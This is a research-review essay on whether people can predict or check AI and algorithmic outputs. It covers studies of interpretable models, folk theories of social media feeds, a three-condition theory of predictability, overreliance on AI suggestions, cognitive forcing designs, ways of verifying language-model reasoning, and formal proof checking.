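The visible formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia team also found the errors in its model by examining it. Participants in the apartment experiments, however, were pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula.

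They also had little reason to try hard. The researchers paid them $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and no real buyer or seller depended on their estimates. Estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms at once. The evidence on correcting mistakes comes from three apartments, all with too many bathrooms and two of them invented. The invented ones have no real price, so the researchers had to rely on their own confident judgement that the model's price was too high.

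People with the two-feature model could also see six features that it ignored, and they may have distrusted it for that reason. They might have trusted it more if told that those six features would not make it more accurate.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether having few features also helps with another task. They showed 796 online workers pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. The workers saw a bar chart of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would predict better.

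The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on people's choices. Participants who saw charts of random numbers chose correctly 55% of the time. Those who saw charts of the weights of two kinds of linear model did no better, at 51% and 54%, and those who saw charts from SHAP, the post-hoc method, reached 62%. The ranking also depended on the data, and after a statistical adjustment, one of the linear models did best with one set of features and worst with another. In the apartment experiments, having fewer features had made a model's output easier to guess, but here it did not help people judge which model was better.

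### School staff and estate agents

In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared different types of model in *It's Just Not That Simple*, using two surveys of people who worked in the relevant fields. They asked 168 people in American school education about a system that predicts which students will fail, and 168 people in real estate about a system that predicts whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Tax assessors could use the housing system to choose houses to inspect.

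Each participant worked with two of four systems, one of them a black box and the other readable:

- a random forest, without any further explanation
- the same random forest with a SHAP chart
- a linear model, with its formula
- a decision tree, with its diagram

For every system, participants also learned which features mattered most overall. They then predicted the system's output for one student or house and named the system's most important feature.

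The black boxes and the readable models did not differ significantly on either task. People predicted the output best with the plain random forest in the education survey and with the random forest plus SHAP in the housing survey. They were best at naming the most important feature with the linear model and the forest with SHAP, and worst with the decision tree. Many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the instructions had told them which features were important. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing than the black boxes.

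Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information confused people. People reported confusion in about a third of the responses. In the education survey, confused people were much worse at predicting outputs, except when they had the random forest without SHAP, but only 14 confused people were in that group. This doesn't show that the extra information caused the confusion, because people who find such tasks hard may both report more confusion and make more mistakes.

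The main result is also weaker than it sounds. Each person answered only one question per task for each system, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between black boxes and readable models. People saw a particular student or house when they were asked which feature was most important to the system as a whole, and the researchers acknowledge that some misunderstood the question. The systems also differed in their architecture, their predictions and the material people saw, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. The apartment experiments avoid that problem, but they provide no evidence about random forests.

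Still, the surveys give some support to the "not necessary" half of Popowski and colleagues' claim. People who were given a list of important features, but couldn't see the mechanism, predicted a random forest's output about as well as they predicted the output of a model whose formula or diagram they could read.

### Bike rentals, with money at stake

More recently, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. A generalized additive model made predictions from six features, such as the temperature and the time of day, and was off by about 80 bikes on average. Only half of the groups saw the model's curve for each feature.

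The researchers also varied how much people could change the model's predictions. Some could not change them at all, some could change them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely. The first two groups had to decide whether to use the model before they made any predictions.

People chose the model significantly more often if they could adjust its predictions, as in the study this experiment set out to repeat (Dietvorst et al., 2018). Seeing the curves raised the share who chose it only slightly, and the difference was not significant. Only 180 people faced this choice, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from seeing them.

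In Bohlen and colleagues' study, which had no planted errors for people to catch, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model. Of those 68, 67 had access to its predictions. Some people can therefore improve on a model's predictions when they have a reason to try.

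## Social media feeds: predicting complex and simple ranking algorithms

Some participants in the apartment experiments could read the model's formula, but social media users rarely can. A platform selects and orders the posts in their feed, and they see which posts rank highest but not why. Popowski and colleagues recreated this situation to test their claim about simple and complex models. Participants studied a feed and then predicted how its algorithm would rank new posts, without being told the rule.

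### Folk theories of the news feed

A decade ago, many people did not know an algorithm chose the posts they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom believed they saw every story from their friends. If they missed one, they assumed they had scrolled past it or visited too rarely. Of the 15 who knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and the other three had heard about it from people or the news.

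People who know that an algorithm exists still have to guess its rule. Researchers call these guesses folk theories, which are informal and usually incomplete explanations of how a system works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), also based on 40 Facebook users, describes ten of them. The news site Quartz lists all ten in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. One theory is that people see more posts from friends they interact with. Another is that plain text reaches more people than photos do, and a third is that Facebook picks posts at random.

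A wrong theory can still be useful. Quartz cites a 1986 study of home thermostats in which some people wrongly thought the dial worked like a tap, letting more heat flow as they turned it up. In some cases, they used less energy than people with a more accurate theory. Other wrong theories waste effort. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook promoted commercial keywords.

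Popowski and colleagues think complexity is the wrong explanation for the bad theories about Facebook's algorithm, which used close to 100,000 factors at the time. Many users have asked for a return to feeds that simply show the newest posts first.

### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues base their theory on earlier psychological work that divides the use of a mental model into three steps. A person recognizes what the system responds to, represents it as a coherent idea, and applies that idea to a new case. The prediction fails if any step fails. They derive one condition from each step.

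People can recognize the algorithm's concept only if it is *available*, meaning that it comes to mind readily when they look at the results. The number of likes is available because every post displays it, but the number of bananas the post's author ate that day is not. Availability also depends on the setting. For example, few people would suspect that an algorithm was sorting political posts by how much they mention sport.

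A person can represent the concept only if it is *compact*, meaning that they can treat it as one chunk. Likes, replies and views can merge into one idea, "engagement". If the platform adds political balance and expected advertising income, most people can no longer hold the combination as one idea. Compactness also depends on the person. A lawyer may have a single concept for speech that American law permits, while a layperson has only a list of cases.

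A person can apply the concept successfully only if it is *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm applies it as the person would. If an algorithm ranks posts by humour, the concept is not aligned for someone who finds different posts funny. "Alignment" here means agreement about one concept, not whether an AI system has acceptable goals.

Image classifiers can fail each condition. Most people can predict the output of an accurate model that separates cats from dogs, because it meets all three. If a model separates American crows from common ravens, the concept is not available to most of us. If it flags ten dog breeds that have nothing in common, the concept is not compact. If it mislabels cats as dogs, it is not aligned.

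According to the theory, people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions. The theory doesn't include the number of parameters or the type of model.

Part of this is true by definition. If someone has found the right concept and the algorithm applies it exactly as they do, their predictions can't be wrong. The theory is informative only if a designer can judge the three conditions in advance and if failing just one of them makes people's predictions much worse, and the experiment tests both.

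### Twenty-five ways to sort political posts

Popowski and colleagues took posts from the home feeds of Twitter/X users and kept only those about politics. They then wrote 25 ranking algorithms and decided which conditions each one met:

| Conditions | Algorithms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three | 5 | most likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual tone; writing quality |
| Fails only availability | 4 | commas as a share of punctuation; number of first-person pronouns |
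| Fails only compactness | 4 | likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
| Fails only alignment | 4 | most likes, with some posts swapped at random |
| Fails two or three | 8 | a "caring" score plus the share of commas |

Some of these algorithms are very simple, since counting pronouns takes only a word list and a few lines of code. Others rely on large neural networks. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 1 for writing quality and factual tone. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a deep learning system that real platforms use to moderate comments.

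The 1,250 participants were Americans recruited online, about 50 for each algorithm. Each person saw a feed of 12 posts, six from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and could load more. Participants were told that the text and the displayed numbers could both matter. After at least a minute with the feed, they answered ten practice questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. They then answered 30 test questions without feedback. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for every correct answer beyond 15.

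People chose the right post 85% of the time for the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, where guessing would give 50%. Even the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the other twenty reached 61.6%. People could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality but did little better than chance with a count of first-person pronouns or commas.

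### What the regression estimates

The main statistical test was a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of a correct answer. It has a term for each condition, one for each pair of conditions and one for all three together. Leaving aside a small difference between the two recruitment sites, the estimates for a typical participant build up like this:

| | Log-odds | Chance of a correct answer |
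|---|---|---|
| No condition met | −0.07 | 48% |
| All three met, single and paired terms only | 0.30 | 57% |
| All three met, with the three-way term | 2.12 | 89% |

The 89% is higher than the observed 85% because it describes a typical participant, while the average includes people who did much worse.

The odds of a correct answer with all three conditions are about 9 times the odds with none. This ratio combines the single, paired and three-way terms, which add up to 2.192. Popowski and colleagues give the ratio as 6.2, but that figure is e^1.826, which uses only the three-way term. It measures how far the odds with all three conditions exceed the odds expected from the separate and paired effects.

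None of the other terms was statistically significant. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that one condition alone is useless. The estimate for alignment alone was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.26, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The regression also accounts for differences between people but not for differences between algorithms that meet the same conditions, so its p-value is little evidence of how the results would extend to an algorithm outside the 25 studied. The gap between 61.6% and 79.6% is more convincing because it is visible without a statistical model.

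### Right predictions from wrong theories

After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each description against the real rule. People whose description matched the rule completely had been right 97.5% of the time, so the rule was easy to apply once understood. Those with a strong match had been right 90% of the time, and those whose description was entirely wrong averaged 55%.

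Only 133 of the 1,250 people gave a description that strongly or completely matched their algorithm, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions. The paper reports this as 61% of the people with such algorithms, but 125 is about half of that group of roughly 250. For the whole group to average 85%, the other half must have averaged between 73% and 80% with theories that matched weakly or not at all.

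They could do this because many features of the posts were correlated. In the pairs that the likes algorithm produced, the post with more likes always had more retweets, replies and views, so a participant who thought the algorithm ranked by any of these would have made no mistakes. For the writing quality algorithm, ranking the less toxic post higher gave the right answer in 85% of pairs. This algorithm also had unusually few completely correct descriptions for one that met all the conditions. Some participants who seemed to predict GPT-4o's judgement of writing may instead have been picking the more polite post.

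Writing quality is one of the experiment's best examples of a complex model that people can predict, but if the platform's users started writing well-written insults, people who relied on politeness would predict wrongly, while those who had understood the rule would not. A useful correlation also did not guarantee success. For the formula with likes, retweets and views, the number of retweets alone would have predicted the order of 82% of pairs, yet average accuracy never exceeded 61.6%. One woman reached 87% on this formula by always ranking the shorter post higher.

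People's wrong guesses were mostly obvious ones. Among those whose algorithm did not use engagement, 44% thought that it did, and 19% wrongly suspected the posting time. The instructions may have encouraged these guesses by listing engagement and posting time as examples of what could matter. About half of all participants (652 people) settled on a theory with a single feature.

More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after a practice question contradicted their first idea. One started with the posting time, added engagement and then wondered about political content. These longer theories rarely specified how the features combined. Some combination of time, likes and politics will fit almost any ranking, so such a theory is nearly impossible to refute, but it is also of little use for predicting the next ranking. Popowski and colleagues suggest that this is why people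 on real platforms hold on to several vague theories at once.

### Guessing a rule and being told it

A person can fail this test even if the rule is easy to understand. If the researchers had told participants that the algorithm ranks posts by the share of commas in their punctuation, participants would only have had to count punctuation marks. Popowski and colleagues make a similar point about a pronoun-based algorithm, which they describe as compact and aligned "once you realize what the algorithm is doing".

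Psychologists have known for decades that a trivial rule can be hard to discover. In a task devised by Peter Wason, the experimenter gives 2, 4, 6 as an example that fits a hidden rule. Participants propose other triples, learn whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they have it. The rule is that the numbers go up. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that only about 20% of people typically identify the rule on their first attempt. Most think of a narrower rule, such as even numbers that rise by two. They test 8, 10, 12, learn that it fits, and become more confident in the wrong rule.

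In their own experiment, 37% of the 60 people without training found the rule within three attempts, compared with 78% of 60 others who had learned to list the properties of the example and test their opposites. The rule was the same for both groups, so the difficulty lay partly in how people searched. Participants in the feed experiment had less freedom to search well, because they could not make up their own posts and see how the algorithm ranked them.

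*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that telling people a rule works better than showing it. Pairs of people played a game in which collecting some coloured shapes earned them a point and collecting others lost them one. The teacher knew the values, and the learner had to collect the right shapes. Some teachers typed messages, while others could only demonstrate by playing the level. Learners who got messages learned the rule better, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one, much as the feed participants did.

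In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from some teachers, who could see only where the valuable objects were. Messages then lost their advantage, because these teachers could not write "pink triangles" and had to refer to particular places. A disclosed rule helps most when both sides can use its terms, as the doctors who read "asthma" on a chart could.

Disclosure would probably help with some of the 25 algorithms much more than others. It should make the comma and pronoun counts easy, since the only condition they fail is availability. It would do less for the formula with likes, retweets and views. Take these two posts:

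| | Likes | Retweets | Views | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 500 | 10 | 10,000 | (500 − 200) / 10,000 = 0.03 |
| Post 2 | 2,000 | 90 | 20,000 | (2,000 − 1,800) / 20,000 = 0.01 |

Anyone can do this sum, but many people would start to estimate after a few pairs, as some of the apartment participants must have done with a much easier formula. For the algorithm that swaps posts at random, knowing the rule would not reveal which posts it had swapped.

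The comma and pronoun counts show that people may fail to infer a simple rule from its results, so they are weak evidence that a simple model can be opaque to a reader who can see it. The apartment model with eight coefficients is better evidence, because people could see the whole formula and it did not help them.

Users of real platforms, however, often have to rely on inference, though they have months instead of twenty minutes and can compare notes. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who coordinate their activity to influence feeds, argues that users can make folk theories more reliable by testing and refining them, though the theories often remain partly wrong. Popowski and colleagues also expect that an obscure rule can become available as people talk about it, but they advise designers not to count on this and to explain the rule from the start.

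### Who chose the algorithms and the posts

The researchers used their own judgment to decide which conditions each algorithm met. They counted "achievement" as available, because people often discuss how social media rewards posts about personal success, and "mentions of time" as unavailable. Another team could have decided either case the other way. In an appendix, the researchers propose more objective measures, such as asking people to list plausible rules after seeing a feed and counting how often the real one comes up, but they did not use these measures in the experiment.

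The experiment also followed earlier runs with a similar design. In the first, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views clearly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. The researchers found that participants had succeeded by using other theories that happened to correlate with the ratio. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those correlations. They then left the ratio out of the final experiment, partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case of compactness.

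Popowski and colleagues report all this openly, and they registered the final hypothesis in advance. But the first run had already included all five algorithms that meet the three conditions, and people had predicted them well. The sixteen algorithms new to the final experiment all fail at least one condition. The final experiment therefore used new algorithms to test whether each condition is necessary, but reused the same five to test whether the three together are sufficient.

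Many of the failing algorithms are also strange. No platform would rank posts by the share of odd digits in their engagement counts, or by ten times one pronoun ratio plus the average word length plus the number of punctuation marks. The researchers acknowledge that some are contrived, and explain that a useful algorithm rarely fails every condition. Still, people can't be expected to guess a formula that nobody would think of using. A harder test of the theory would use an algorithm that a platform might adopt and that narrowly fails one condition. Few of the 25 algorithms come from real platforms, and none adapts to the individual user.

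The test questions were easy in that each paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Two posts drawn at random would form such a pair only about 3% of the time (2 × 1/8 × 1/8). Closer pairs would hardly be more difficult for the likes algorithm, because the like counts are on the screen. For writing quality, GPT-4o might give two mediocre posts the same rating, and people would have little basis for predicting which ranked higher. The likes algorithm was already significantly more predictable than the other four algorithms that met the conditions, and closer pairs would probably increase the difference.

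A narrower version of the result for complex models holds despite these objections. Three of the five predictable algorithms relied on large neural networks, and people with no access to their weights could tell which posts they would rank very high or very low. A model therefore does not need a simple architecture for people to predict its behaviour, and they can do so without understanding its mechanism, as with the small network that adds on a clock face.

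### Predicting an algorithm's mistakes

Popowski and colleagues limit their theory to what an algorithm does with given inputs. They write that people often need to understand an algorithm's internal workings to detect its errors, and that the theory would have to be extended to cover this.

The alignment condition helps explain why. Someone who predicts a writing-quality model by asking which post is better written assumes that the model's rankings match their own judgement. If they match in 95% of cases, the person will predict those correctly and be surprised by the other 5%. Knowing the mechanism can help people find such cases in advance, as it did with the sparse network that failed to close long nested lists.

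Glasgow and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to predict how well an image classifier would perform. The participants did not improve over several trials, and they tended to assume that the classifier saw pictures the way they did.

How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who browses for entertainment may only need to know that a feed favours popular posts and moves inappropriate ones down. Popowski and colleagues contrast this user with a person who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery. That person needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate, and can't work this out from the general meaning of the word.

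## The effort of checking an AI's answer

People who can't predict an AI's mistakes can still try to catch them by checking each answer before acting on it, but often they don't. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts an AI's wrong answer. Explanations were supposed to prevent this, since a reader who noticed bad reasoning would reject the conclusion. In most experiments, explanations made no difference, and in some they led people to accept more wrong answers.

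*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which improves merely because explanations are present. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, though not always consciously. Popowski and colleagues also think cognitive effort strongly affects whether people override an AI's errors.

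### When checking pays

Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each maze they solve correctly, and an AI's suggestions are right 80% of the time. Accepting every suggestion earns an average of 40 cents per maze and takes no effort. Checking can add at most 10 cents to that average, so it is worthwhile only if the person would make the effort for less than 10 cents.

Suppose solving an easy maze alone takes 4 cents' worth of effort and solving a hard one takes 30. Following a path the AI has highlighted takes 3, and following the same path from written directions takes 15. If the path is wrong, which happens one time in five, the person also has to solve the maze alone.

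| Maze and strategy | Effort in cents | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Either maze, accept the suggestion | 0 | 40 |
| Easy, solve it alone | 4 | 46 |
| Easy, follow the highlighted path | 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 | 46.2 |
| Hard, solve it alone | 30 | 20 |
| Hard, follow the highlighted path | 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 9 | 41 |
| Hard, follow written directions | 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 21 | 29 |

Checking is worth the effort in the easy maze with or without an explanation, but in the hard maze only with the highlighted path. If the reward fell to 1 cent, checking could add only a fifth of a cent, and accepting the AI's answer without checking would be the best choice in every case.

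By the same calculation, people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If its suggestions were right 99% of the time, checking could add only half a cent to the original reward. Someone who reasoned this way would stop checking and miss all the remaining errors.

### Mazes with a path through the wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in exactly 80% of cases, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the error. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Someone guessing at random would accept 25% of them.

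| Study | People | What varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; highlighted path or no explanation | The path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made an error | None with the most obvious version |
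| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | Lower with 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation | Not the outcome; the study measured what people would give up for an explanation |

The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would also help in the medium mazes. They suggest that these mazes were still too easy for the path to save much effort. That may be so, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be before such help saves much effort.

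The second study is relevant to the difference between computational and cognitive simplicity. The written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path as the highlighting, but they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. People had to translate each word into a step on the maze.

In the version that made the error most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three wrong suggestions. Designers could rarely copy this approach, because software that can mark the illegal step could reject the answer without a person checking it.

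When mazes are large or directions are given in writing, people might also try to check the AI's answer and fail, rather than choose not to check. The fourth study shows that effort matters too. The same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more, although the mazes were no easier.

In the fifth study, people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The lower amount changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for written directions. They therefore valued explanations most when the explanations saved the most work, as the theory predicts.

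People can weigh effort against benefits and still choose badly if they misjudge the effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, those who used it took 10 seconds longer than those who worked alone. Using AI didn't correct the mistake. People who had to use it for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, compared with 27.7% of people who had started alone. The studies tested decisions about using AI, not checking it, so people's errors about checking could be larger or smaller.

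### A maze and a lung scan

Only some tasks allow an explanation that makes the AI's answer easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve a joint decision only if they help the person verify the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Solving a maze has been compared to solving an NP-complete problem, because finding a way through can mean exploring every passage, while checking a highlighted path only means following it. When answers are easy to check, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and the AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. If they accept those answers and solve the rest themselves, still with 80% accuracy, they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

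A small change to the question removes this advantage. If the task is to say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. But if the maze has loops, the person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest.

Suppose an AI examines a lung scan, diagnoses cancer and highlights the area that influenced it most. If that area is a flaw in the image outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But it could still be correct, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch and saves no time. If the area is a suspicious shadow inside the lung, the AI has a credible reason but may still be wrong, so the doctor still has to judge whether the shadow is cancer. Some predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime,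 can't be verified at all when people need them.

Fok and Weld apply the same reasoning to readable models. The weights of a large linear model may describe exactly how it reached an answer, but it isn't practical for anyone to use them to check that the answer is right. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations can help people debug or audit a model. The pneumonia model and the apartment experiments both fit this distinction between checking an answer and debugging or auditing a model.

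Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, showing people the AI's answers and confidence scores was enough to achieve it without any explanation. The results fit the argument strikingly well, but it was only after they had appeared that Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

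### Making people think first

If people don't check an AI's answer because accepting it is easier, designers can make accepting it harder. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it missed the main source of carbohydrates, so people could have caught the error by comparing its list with the photograph.

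Two of the interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. Three others withheld the suggestion until people clicked a button, waited 30 seconds, or made their own choice. Some participants worked without AI.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
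| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with the forcing interfaces followed its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. But they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Overall, they did barely better than the group that saw the suggestion immediately. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for that group, so the forcing interfaces apparently also made them reject some good advice.

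To see who benefited, the researchers used a short questionnaire to measure Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among high scorers, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements on the difficult meals from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. But both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%) on the easier half of the task, spotting the main source of carbohydrates.

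People rated the forcing interfaces as more complex, but on average they didn't trust or like them significantly less. Among individuals, however, the more someone trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one whose users accept more of the AI's errors.

### Reading what a language model wrote

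To check an argument written by a language model, a reader has to find the weak point in a text that sounds reasonable throughout. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted faults in AI-written reasoning about moral situations, each presented with a picture. Each of the 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

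| Planted fault | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page, but to find a missing step they have to work out what should have been there, which is closer to doing the reasoning themselves. Park and colleagues report that missing steps are also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of six models. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about two-fifths, but it had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict. Participants had to answer a direct question about errors, so ordinary readers probably notice fewer.

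The layout of an AI's reasoning can make it easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats, all with the same content.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
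| Coloured text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The differences in time between formats were not significant, so the students checked better without clearly taking longer. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%. The share of students who found the wrong step is more informative, and the diagram had a larger lead on that measure. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment can't show whether the new formats also made students more likely to doubt correct reasoning.

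An answer's length also matters, but perhaps not in a simple way. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to critical-thinking questions. When an answer was wrong, the estimated chance that they noticed was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Only seven answers were wrong, so each percentage is based on two or three questions, and the medium answers may have contained errors that were easier to spot. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), a study of more than 84,000 real conversations about money and health, also found no fixed relationship between an answer's length and signs that its reader was struggling. For example, a varied vocabulary was associated with less repeated prompting when answers were short, but this association weakened as answers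 got longer.

Readers also need something to check the answer against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to verify details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but those with the explanation accepted more wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so it often argued for false ones. This result fits Fok and Weld's account well, because readers can use a paragraph from the source as evidence but would have to verify an explanation first.

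People who have the means to check an AI's answer may still check it poorly. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants in a study of chatbot searches used a fact-checking tool at least once, but overreliance persisted. Some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot to confirm it.

Another approach is to tell people which parts of an answer deserve attention. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, some about each step of its reasoning, and some about each word. People who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web and opened links less often, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. Those who saw it for each word agreed with the model more. None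 of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

*U-Lens* (2026) describes a more successful tool, which helps people choose where to use a limited number of checks. Participants had five checks each and wasted an average of 0.13 checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 when they had only confidence cues. They also finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. The two studies used different tasks, but they suggest that uncertainty displays work better when they direct people to a check than when they replace it.

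When checking an AI's answers remains laborious, some people stop using it. One user in the interview study *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) had stopped asking language models for research papers because the models kept inventing them. Sorting the real papers from the fake ones took at least as long as an ordinary search. In the same study, 22 participants had stopped using language models for particular tasks but still used them for others.

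### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a computer can take over the checking completely. Someone, or an AI, writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts each line only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, two rules are enough to define addition, where "next" means the following number:

a + 0 = a

a + next(b) = next(a + b)

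To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, one writes 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4. To check each step, a program only has to compare the expression with the pattern in a rule. A long proof may contain millions of such steps, but none is harder to check than these.

A person can follow every step of a proof and still miss the idea. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A standard proof starts with 1 = 1² and then shows that adding the next odd number to n² gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A checker accepts this at once, but a reader may still wonder why odd numbers should produce squares. A picture of an n by n square of dots shows why. Enlarging the square by one row and one column adds n dots along one side, n along another and one in the corner, for a total of 2n + 1, which is the next odd number.

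There is a strong case for valuing machine verification even without such insight. A proof checker checks every step, whereas human readers may skip steps and rely too much on an answer because they are tired, it sounds confident, or the reward for checking is too small. An engineer who needs to know that a braking program can never reach a dangerous state benefits from a checked proof even if nobody finds it illuminating. Mathematicians can also study a verified proof later without the risk of spending years trying to understand something false.

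Many mathematicians want understanding as well as solutions. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. The Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a return to a science centred on human understanding (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026, *Understanding-First AI Engineering*).

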